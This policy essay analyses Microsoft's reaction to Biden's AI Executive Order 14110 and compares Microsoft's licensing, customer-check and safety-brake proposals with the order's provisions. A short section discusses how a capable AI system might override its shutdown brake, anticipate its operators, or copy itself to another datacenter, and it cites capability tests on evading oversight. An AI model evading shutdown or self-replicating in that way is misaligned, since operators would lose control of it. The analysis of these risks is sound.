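# Microsoft's welcome for Biden's AI Executive Order 14110 and its response to the revocation

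## What Brad Smith said about the order, and the background to it

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI). Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, welcomed it the same day as "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology". The next day, the White House (2023) reprinted his statement, with the label "Tweet", on a page of reactions. The order stayed in force until President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

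Smith wrote that the order "builds on" the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House that summer and "complements international efforts through the G7 Hiroshima Process". He also wrote that AI promises to "lower costs and improve services for the Federal government", and that Microsoft looked forward to working with US officials.

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so it had a large interest in AI policy. Smith had spent much of 2023 asking for regulation. In a speech in Washington that May, he called for a new federal regulator to license cutting-edge AI development, CNN (2023) reported. He also asked Biden for an executive order that was narrower than the one Biden later signed. It would have required federal agencies that buy AI tools to apply the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute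 of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. A president can therefore tell agencies what to study, publish and buy, and can use existing statutory authority in new ways.

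Most of Biden's 2023 order consisted of instructions to agencies. For the part that bound companies, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency control over domestic industry. Trump and Biden had both used it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A president cannot pass a new law by executive order, or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Presidents have set up advisory committees by order, but a general licensing requirement would need an act of Congress, as would a new regulator with its own budget and the power to refuse a company permission to train a model. Biden could not have created the licensing regime Microsoft wanted by signing an order, so its absence from the order is little evidence of what the White House thought of the idea.

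Executive orders are also easy to undo, because a later president can revoke one without asking Congress. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, and some policies have gone back and forth for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule about trade unions. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join one. Bill Clinton reversed that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's in 2009.

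*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. It sets out eight principles, which cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Under these headings, it gave agencies many tasks, such as setting standards for testing AI systems and for labelling AI-generated content. It also required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*, put this more strongly, saying that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them. He then described a duty to report, which is much less than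 a duty to obtain permission.

### The voluntary commitments

The commitments that Smith mentioned grew out of a meeting in May 2023, when the White House called in Microsoft and three other companies and gave them what Smith later called "homework". Each had to show what it was prepared to do about the safety, security and transparency of AI. FedScoop's *Microsoft's Brad Smith said AI 'homework' from White House helped speed pace* reports Smith's account, which he gave at Davos in January 2024. Microsoft submitted a first draft on a Sunday. On Monday morning Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, congratulated the company on being first and graded its work "Incomplete". Smith thought the exercise broke a familiar cycle in which policymakers make a demand and industry replies that it is impractical. Smith was a participant, and his account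 flatters both sides (Prabhakar was on the same panel), but it shows how closely Microsoft worked with the officials whose order it later praised.

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that seven companies had signed AI commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems internally and externally, partly through independent experts, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats.

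Microsoft endorsed all of the commitments and added more of its own. In a document dated two days before the announcement, Microsoft (2023) listed fourteen commitments. It promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model, and to have outside experts test such a model for dangerous capabilities before release. It also promised to attach a record of origin to images made with Bing and Designer, and to publish a yearly report on how it managed AI. The promises were weaker for models that Microsoft sold but had not built. For OpenAI's models, which it offered through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft promised to refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI made available.

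Smith's claim that the order "builds on" these commitments is accurate, and Biden used almost the same words at the signing. But the claim leaves out a change that Jones (2023) pointed out in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*. Companies had agreed in July to share information voluntarily, and the order made sharing it a legal duty. The difference was probably small for Microsoft, because it had already promised to test its models and share summaries of the results, and a legal duty would also bind competitors that had promised nothing.

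### The G7 Hiroshima Process

The Hiroshima Process is named after the Japanese city where the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed in May 2023 to work on common rules for advanced AI. This work produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop such systems. Biden said on October 30 that the G7 had "just set out" the code, which he described as the first of its kind.

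In Microsoft's July 21 post *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, Smith wrote that he looked forward to seeing the White House commitments enter the international discussion about a code of conduct. Three days before Biden signed the order, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) named the Hiroshima Process and the voluntary commitments together as examples of governments moving quickly. Smith repeated this pairing in the second sentence of his statement.

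Microsoft sells the same products in many countries, so it is easy to see why international alignment would appeal to it. A month after the order, Microsoft released a 48-page report. According to Global News' *AI not an immediate existential threat but 'safety brakes' needed*, Smith used the report to back an approach that would let a system certified as safe in one jurisdiction qualify in another. He compared this to the uniform standards that let an airliner fly between Brussels and New York without a refit. The order loosely complemented the Hiroshima Process, since one of the order's eight principles committed the government to working with allies on a common framework for AI's risks. But the G7 code is voluntary, while part of the order was mandatory for companies.

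### Cheaper and better federal services

Smith's third claim is more about AI than about the order. He gave no figures or examples for it, which is normal for a tweet. Microsoft had its most direct commercial interest in this claim, because it sells cloud computing and AI services to governments, including the US government.

That interest went beyond the sales themselves. In a paper on how governments buy AI, Microsoft (2023) argued that government endorsement of responsible AI would "inspire confidence for wider market adoption". Discussing the order with Scientific American, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said the government is such a large customer that its requirements for suppliers tend to spread to everyone else. Microsoft had helped to develop the NIST framework and said that its internal rules were already closely aligned with it, so when Smith asked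 in May for an order on federal purchasing, he was asking the government to prefer suppliers that worked much as Microsoft did.

Other companies that sell to the government made similar statements. Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* quotes Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent Alphabet, on making government services "better, faster, and more secure". Amazon promised to support its "customers in the public sector" as they carried out the order. These statements suggest that the big cloud providers saw the order partly as a sales opportunity, though they don't show that Smith was wrong about costs and services.

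### What the statement left out

Smith did not mention licences for the most capable models or "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a built-in means of shutting off an AI system that controls critical infrastructure. Microsoft had endorsed both in writing in July. He also did not mention the new reporting duty, which much of the press coverage led with. He did not call on Congress to legislate, whereas Biden said in the signing speech, "We need Congress to act."

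Three sentences leave little room, so the omissions alone are weak evidence of what Microsoft thought. But the company seems not to have said more elsewhere that week. The index of its policy blog shows a post on October 27 and the next on November 2. The news items that Microsoft (2023) published on October 30 and 31 covered matters such as a partnership with Siemens and a jobs programme in South Africa. Smith wrote the November 2 post, *A new world of security* (Microsoft, 2023), a long piece that announced a company-wide cybersecurity programme, described how AI could help to defend networks, and urged governments to treat cloud services as critical infrastructure under international law. He did not mention the order, although Biden had said three days earlier that the order directed two departments to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

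Microsoft had not dropped its proposals. In an interview with The Canadian Press at the end of November, carried by Global News, Smith said governments and businesses needed to move faster, and AI systems running electrical grids, water systems and traffic should have an off switch. He said Canada had a tradition it could build on "to adopt something like this", and added, "I hope it'll be the first." If he meant safety brakes, as the context suggests, he did not think the US order had introduced them.

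### Other reactions that day

Smith's response on October 30 was warm, but Aaron Levie's was warmer. Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, called the order "the gold standard for how governments should be regulating AI right now" and liked that it limited oversight to practical risks. Walker was more guarded. He said Google was still reviewing the order and was confident that its existing practices would align with the order's principles. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the administration for its leadership.

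Several of those who welcomed the order also said it was not enough. BSA (2023), a trade association for business software companies, said in its headline that legislation was still needed. It suggested a law requiring organisations that develop or use high-risk AI to assess it systematically for bias or discrimination. Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress must "enshrine these initiatives & standards into law" and promised a bill. Maria Cantwell, a senator from Microsoft's home state of Washington, also asked for legislation in a press release preserved by Vote Smart as *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023).

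Senator Blumenthal said that the order mirrored a framework for AI legislation that he had drawn up with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and he used the order to press for that legislation. Smith had testified about the framework before a Senate subcommittee on September 12, and Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) quotes his view that it was "a strong and positive step" towards regulating AI effectively. Smith did not mention the legislation when he responded to the order seven weeks later.

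The White House page is a poor guide to overall opinion because it collects only favourable statements. Its introduction says that members of Congress, technology companies and civil society leaders "applauded" the order. It quotes a single sentence of appreciation from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. In the full statement, which appears in its *AI EO Timeline* (2023), the Chamber also complained of "substantive and process problems". It feared that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for consultation and lead to badly informed rules, and it warned regulators not to exceed the powers that Congress gave them. The White House kept the passages in which Blumenthal and others asked for legislation, so it seems to have left out criticism of the order but not calls to go further.

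It apparently did not trim Smith's statement, though, since Fox Business quoted the same three sentences with nothing added.

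## What Microsoft had asked for: licences, safety brakes and customer checks

Smith had already made the proposals that he left out of his October statement. On May 25, 2023, he gave a speech in Washington to accompany Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (2023), which the company called a blueprint. He defended most of the paper's proposals in his Senate testimony on September 12.

The blueprint has five parts. Microsoft wanted governments to build on the NIST framework, to require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and to write laws that match the structure of AI technology. The fourth part covers transparency and academic research, and the fifth covers partnerships between companies and governments. For example, Microsoft supported a public registry of high-risk AI systems and a National AI Research Resource that would give academics more computing power. It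 presented the blueprint as a starting point that would "benefit from broader discussion and require deeper development".

### Three layers of technology

Microsoft proposed different rules for three layers of AI technology. Applications, such as ChatGPT, are the programs people use. They rely on models, such as GPT-4. Datacenters supply the computing power to train and run the models. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use. The supercomputer had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

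Microsoft thought existing law was mostly enough for AI applications, though regulators would need more AI experts to enforce it. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it decides who gets a mortgage, even if it uses AI to decide. Microsoft wanted new laws and licences for the most powerful models and the datacenters that host them.

In September, Smith went further and told Senator Blumenthal that the highest-risk applications should need a government licence too, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2025). "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said. He later described high-risk applications as those whose decisions could affect privacy, civil liberties or children, a much larger group than the few models in the blueprint.

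### Licences for the most capable models

Microsoft wanted licences to be required only for what it called highly capable models, a small number at the frontier. Most models do a single task, such as translating text, and would need no licence.

Deciding which models should require a licence is difficult. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold, so that developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Regulators can measure computation, and it is a rough guide to what a model can do. But Microsoft expected it to become a worse guide over time, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same amount. It therefore wanted governments to switch "in short order" to a threshold based on a model's abilities, especially those that matter for safety and security. Researchers were still working out how to define such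 abilities, and the blueprint doesn't list them or give a number for the compute threshold. Biden's order later used a provisional figure of 10^26 operations.

In July, experts told Axios (2023) that more computing power does not necessarily mean more risk. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, said that many other things matter, such as the quality of the data and whether a model can use the internet. Smith told the senators that GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, but would be fairly easy to regulate because such models are expensive and rare. An academic might build a cheap open-source model, one that anyone can download and modify, that does only four things well but could help someone create a dangerous virus. A compute threshold would miss that model, a problem Smith called a "conundrum". He said Microsoft was trying to build safeguards into its datacenters so that open-source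 models could run there safely, but these would not help if someone ran the model elsewhere.

A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities. Its own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release. The terms of release would depend on how risky the model seemed and on how well users and regulators could manage the remaining risk. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model to check that its safeguards worked and that people could still control it. Microsoft wanted this last step because, despite its own tests, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only after users had tried it.

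Microsoft's blueprint referred to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, which leaves unclear whether the government could stop a company from training one. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Smith about this at the hearing. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. A company might have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, but it would need approval only before release. He compared this to Boeing building a new plane, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before an airline can fly it.

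The licensing proposal is limited because someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer had applied for a licence. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that even a very large model would fit on a USB drive. But Dally thought that governments could effectively regulate only the use of models, since developers who could not create them in the US would do so elsewhere.

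The new federal agency that Smith had called for would run the licensing system. Google and IBM preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, which know their own industries. The disagreement was limited, because Smith did not want the new agency to replace those regulators. He told the senators that the Food and Drug Administration should go on approving drugs and would need its own ability to assess AI.

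### Datacenter licences and customer checks

Microsoft also wanted companies to need a licence to operate datacenters for highly capable models. It argued that this would help enforcement because these models need huge amounts of computing power, so a regulator that knows what is happening in the datacenters can find out who is training or running one.

To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and possibly comply with export controls. It would then have continuing duties, such as exchanging information about threats with developers and the regulator. Microsoft also suggested that operators could report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, which would help the regulator catch a developer that had not applied for a licence.

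Some of these duties belong to a scheme that Microsoft called KY3C, after the "know your customer" rules in banking. Banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are, and monitor transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft wanted AI companies to know their cloud, their customers and their content. A developer would "know its cloud" by running its highly capable models only in licensed datacenters. For sensitive uses, whichever company dealt directly with a customer (the developer, the application provider or the datacenter operator) would have to know who that customer was. The content rule, meant to benefit the public, would require companies to label video and audio that AI had generated or altered, at least where it could do significant harm.

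As an example of customer checks, Blumenthal told the senators that a company leasing out a supercomputer should make sure its customer isn't the People's Liberation Army. Microsoft had not worked out who should collect and keep the customer data, though. Smith also acknowledged in his written testimony to the Senate, published by Microsoft, that the checks could conflict with privacy and freedom of expression. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a paper from the month of Biden's order, recommended that the US government set up such a scheme and cited Microsoft's proposals as possible additions to it.

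### How safety brakes would work

Microsoft wanted a rule requiring safety brakes for AI in critical infrastructure, an idea it took from elevators. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own elevator above a crowd in New York, and a brake caught the car. Cities later required such brakes.

The government would first decide which systems need a brake. The US recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, and much of the AI in them is harmless, so Microsoft suggested starting with systems that meet four criteria:

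- They take decisions or actions that affect large networks.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
- They operate autonomously or semi-autonomously.
- They pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

A customer service chatbot at an electricity company would not qualify. Smith told the Senate that relatively few existing systems would, but he wanted to start writing the rules before there were more such systems.

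The developer of a covered system would have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or shut down the system when it occurs. The system's operator would have to test it regularly and prove that people could stay in control. The system could run only in a licensed datacenter, whose operator would need a separate way to stop it.

The electrical grid was one of Smith's usual examples. Suppose a utility uses an AI system to run a regional grid. The system reads thousands of sensors and opens and closes switches without waiting for approval, and a serious mistake could black out several cities, so it meets all four criteria. A sensor fails, and the system starts to disconnect healthy power lines. The developer's brake should detect that these commands are abnormal, cut the system off from the switches, and hand control to the engineers on duty. The engineers should be ready,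 because the utility has had to test the brake with them and prove to the regulator that it works. If the brake fails, the datacenter operator can stop the model or block its connection to the grid.

But a grid is harder to stop safely than an elevator because it needs constant adjustment. Shutting off the system that runs it could cause a blackout unless people or simpler software can take over immediately. Microsoft expected utilities, datacenter operators and regulators to coordinate closely. It did not say who would decide to use the datacenter's brake, or what would happen if the utility objected.

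### The request for an executive order

Smith asked Biden for much less than he asked of Congress. Microsoft wanted the government to make following the NIST framework a condition of some sales to it. The framework is voluntary guidance meant to help organisations "govern, map, measure, and manage" the risks of their AI systems.

The condition would apply to vendors of "critical decision systems", which Microsoft defined as AI that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Software that helps decide who receives a government benefit would probably count. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, would tell them to buy such systems only from vendors that had attested to following the framework to a minimum standard. A new office at NIST could set the standard and help train the officials who buy AI.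 In September, Smith suggested that Congress impose a similar condition on companies that bid for federal contracts, starting with the same systems and perhaps adding others later.

Such an attestation is only a vendor's statement about itself, and Microsoft did not propose that anyone check it. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified beside Smith, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that even audits and certifications were "half measures", which companies could turn into box-checking exercises. He wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition. Smith agreed that this was no time for half measures, but self-attestation is weaker than the audits Hartzog had criticised.

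### Smith's support for the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework for AI legislation four days before the hearing. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five aims: licensing under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

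The licensing proposal was close to Microsoft's, and Smith supported it. He also wanted Congress to replace Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI. The main change he requested was to add more to the framework about using AI to improve public services. He did not discuss private lawsuits against AI companies at the hearing, although Blumenthal had called them "very, very important" in his opening statement.

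In July, Paul Barrett of New York University had told Axios that he expected companies to follow a familiar pattern of supporting regulation in general and then objecting to every specific bill. Smith's support for the framework is only weak evidence against this, because the framework was an outline that left most of the hard questions open. Smith would not commit to a more specific request from Hawley, to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, from 13. He said he wasn't asking for trust, which was why the framework included a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

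### Would licensing protect large companies?

Many people suspected that Microsoft wanted licences because they would hold back its competitors. On the day the blueprint came out, Kahn (2023) predicted in Fortune that there would be a controversy over "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. GeekWire pointed out that few other companies could match the nearly 350 people Microsoft had working on AI governance. Brooks said Stability AI was hesitant about "a line in the sand" that would let a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research while shutting out other developers. Even Hawley, who wanted licences, said it would defeat the purpose if only major corporations could comply.

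Developers of open-source models had the most to lose. Kahn explained that they cannot know their customers, because anyone can download the models and use them for almost any purpose. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Meta's open-source model LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine". He also warned in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* that the government would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop people from training frontier models without permission.

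Microsoft could also have profited from licensing by renting out datacenters. If developers could run their best models only in licensed datacenters, they would have to rent space from a licensed company or build their own, and Microsoft was one of the few companies with suitable datacenters to rent out. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) described cloud computing as a $600 billion market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) asked whether the licensing that Microsoft had lobbied for would bring stronger scrutiny or "tip the scales in favor of incumbents".

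Microsoft had replies to some of this. It wrote in the blueprint that a licensed datacenter need not belong to a large cloud provider "such as Microsoft". Companies that run critical infrastructure could qualify for a licence "in their own right", and AI developers could build their own datacenters or choose among several vendors. Smith told the senators that a licence should not be so hard to get that "only a small number of big companies can get it". In his written testimony, he listed the effect on open-source models among the details Congress would have to consider deeply.

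These replies show that Microsoft did not ask for a legal monopoly, but they don't address cost. A right to build a licensed datacenter is little use to a company that can't afford one. The charge is weaker against the model licences, because most companies training frontier models in 2023 were large or had large backers, and a small start-up would have been well below any sensible threshold. It is strongest on open-source models, where Microsoft acknowledged the problem but offered no way for a developer to give a model away and still know who was using it.

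### Could an AI system get round its brake?

Microsoft itself raised the other main objection, that a sufficiently capable AI system might override its safety brake, or predict how people would respond and work around them. It answered by citing tests by the Alignment Research Center, an independent research group, which had checked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The center had concluded that neither model was capable enough to do these things.

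That answer is out of date. Developers have replaced both models with far more capable ones, and the 2023 results are no evidence about a system that a utility might install today. Microsoft recognised that the results were temporary. It called for continued research and testing across the industry, and gave the need to prepare for stronger models as a reason to license them.

The datacenter brake is a better answer because an operator can cut power to a server whether or not the AI system cooperates. But the operator would have to notice the problem in time, and the brake would fail if the system had already copied itself to another datacenter.

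## How much of Microsoft's agenda the order contained

Biden's order touched on all of Microsoft's main proposals, mostly in a weaker form. It called for reports where Microsoft wanted licences, and for risk assessments and guidelines where Microsoft wanted safety brakes. This table compares the proposals with the order's text, as printed in the Federal Register.

| Microsoft's proposal | What the order did | Section |
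|---|---|---|
| Licences for highly capable models | Required reports on training, security and test results | 4.2(a) |
| Licences for the datacenters that host them | Required reports on the location and power of very large computing clusters | 4.2(a) |
| Customer checks for sensitive uses | Called for rules on identity checks and training reports, for foreign cloud customers only | 4.2(c)–(d) |
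| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Called for risk assessments and guidelines, with steps towards making them mandatory | 4.3 |
| Labels on AI-generated video and audio | Called for research and guidance, then labels on the government's own content | 4.5 |
| Attestation by government suppliers | Called for risk management rules for agencies | 10.1 |
| A National AI Research Resource | Called for a pilot within 90 days | 5.2 |

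The closest match was the least controversial proposal, the shared computing resource for academics.

### Reports instead of licences

Under Section 4.2(a), the commerce secretary had to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included a model that helps non-experts make biological weapons and one that evades human control through deception.

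A company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how it secured those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

The order required much the same information as a developer would have supplied when applying for Microsoft's proposed licence. But under the order the government could not refuse permission, and the duty to test was weak, whereas Microsoft's licence would have made testing compulsory. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

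The order adopted even less of Microsoft's agenda on datacenters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order did not require the cluster to meet any security or safety standards, whereas Microsoft's proposed licence would have.

The legal basis helps explain why Biden required only reports. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information needed to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) accepted that this power could plausibly cover the reporting duty. But Mehra thought Biden had stretched the act, because earlier presidents had mostly used it to secure supplies of physical goods, and AI was not in short supply.

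The act's definition of national defence covers the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems, so the government has a reasonable reply. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. Even on a generous reading, though, a power to collect information would not let the government stop a company from releasing a model.

### The compute thresholds

Biden set thresholds for both kinds of report, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own. A developer had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations. An owner had to report a cluster if it was in a single datacenter, had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

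A cluster exactly at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the 10^26-operation reporting threshold for models in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, so at 40 percent of full speed, the same run would take about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

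These were very large machines by the standards of 2023. The Iowa supercomputer that Microsoft described in its blueprint had more than 10,000 GPUs. If each performed 3 × 10^14 operations per second, a reasonable figure for a leading chip of 2020, the machine would perform about 3 × 10^18 per second, or 3 percent of the threshold. At that speed, it would need more than a year to reach 10^26 operations.

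The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, a thousand times lower than its general one. This partly addressed Smith's "conundrum" about dangerous models that take little computing power to train, but it would not cover such a model if it were trained mainly on text. For open models in general, the order called for a public consultation and a report to the president, so it left the same problem unsolved as Microsoft had.

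Microsoft wanted to switch to a threshold based on models' abilities, and the order left room for that change. The order defined dual-use models by what they could do, and it required the Commerce Department to update the technical thresholds regularly.

The department did not take the opportunity when it proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*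 explained that they would also have to answer the bureau's follow-up questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the reports "vital" for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", though the rule set no such standards. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as never finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. The department had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order two months later.

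Microsoft correctly warned that compute would not last as a measure. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

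So if the 2023 threshold had survived unchanged, Anthropic could have trained several of the world's most capable models without reporting them. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, although it expected to be affected more than most of its competitors. A cluster just large enough to meet the 2023 order's separate threshold for computing clusters could theoretically reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours.

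If algorithms keep improving, lowering the number would help only temporarily. McCandlish also wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, which is close to what Microsoft had proposed three years earlier.

### Checks on cloud customers

The order's customer checks look like Microsoft's KY3C proposal, but they were narrower in one way and broader in another. They covered companies that rent out computing power, which the order calls Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers. Under section 4.2(c), the commerce secretary had to propose rules requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Under section 4.2(d), foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records such as names, payment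 details and IP addresses.

Microsoft wanted checks for sensitive uses, regardless of where the customer came from. The order adopted Microsoft's proposal that datacenter operators report large training runs, but only for foreign customers. Providers did not have to report American customers' runs, though a developer above the threshold would still have to report its own model.

The law again explains much of the difference. Biden wrote to the Speaker of the House that he had based these two sections on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats from abroad. The sections built on an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to check their customers. Trump's order came more than two years before the blueprint, so the resemblance to KY3C is poor evidence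 that Microsoft shaped this part of Biden's order.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run "Customer Identification Programs", which the bureau compared to the "know your customer" rules in other industries. Microsoft had made the same comparison. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) called the duties "significant".

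Microsoft submitted its comments on April 29, 2024, the deadline. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and to limit how much information providers would have to collect.

BSA, to which Microsoft belongs, had filed comments four days earlier (BSA, 2024). It wanted a narrower rule that focused on foreign ownership and cost providers less. The department received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*), and Amazon Web Services warned that the requirements could themselves create security problems. The department did not finalise this rule before the revocation either.

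Microsoft had promoted the principle behind this specific rule, but its filing asked for the rule to be scaled back. That does not contradict the blueprint, which had left the details of customer checks open. It does fit Paul Barrett's prediction that companies would object once they saw the details.

### Critical infrastructure without a brake

Section 4.3 covered the systems that Microsoft wanted to fit with safety brakes. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess within 90 days, and every year after that, how AI might make it more vulnerable to failures and attacks. The Department of Homeland Security then had to work the NIST framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators.

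These voluntary guidelines could have become mandatory. Within 240 days of their completion, the White House had to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" to mandate all or part of them. If every official had used the full time allowed, the deadline would have been December 23, 2024, four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

But section 4.3 did not require a way to shut off an AI system, specify which systems were dangerous enough to need one, or require operators to prove that people could stay in control. An agency could perhaps have added such a rule later under its existing powers over a particular industry. In the example of the regional electrical grid, the utility would have received guidelines on managing AI risks, but the order would not have required it to install or test a brake.

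The section also created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise the department. In April 2024, the department named Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to the board. The seat gave Microsoft a chance to argue for safety brakes, but the board could not require them.

### Labels and federal purchasing

Microsoft had proposed requiring companies to label AI-generated content, but Section 4.5 of the order did not do so. It told the Commerce Department to report on methods for labelling and detecting such content, and then to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget would use that guidance to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published.

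The order's steps on labeling AI-generated content had consecutive deadlines of 240, 180 and 180 days. The last deadline fell in June 2025, five months after the revocation. Even if all the steps had been completed, the order would not have required private companies to label deepfakes they made.

The order came closer to Microsoft's request that government suppliers attest to following the NIST framework, but it placed requirements on agencies rather than suppliers. Section 10.1 required the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affected people's rights or safety. These would draw on the NIST framework and could include testing for discrimination, monitoring systems in use, and letting people have a human review decisions against them.

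The order placed the main duty on the government as a user of AI and only indirectly on its suppliers. In one respect this was stricter than Microsoft's plan, which relied on suppliers' own assurances. The order told the Office of Management and Budget to make recommendations on "independent evaluation of vendors' claims" and to find a way to align contracts with the office's guidance. The office issued its main guidance in March 2024 and a further memorandum on buying AI that autumn, so this part of the order got further than the two Commerce Department rules.

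Agencies also had to keep publishing lists of how they used AI. The lists resembled the public registry of high-risk systems that Microsoft supported, but left out systems used only by private companies.

### Did the welcome cost Microsoft anything?

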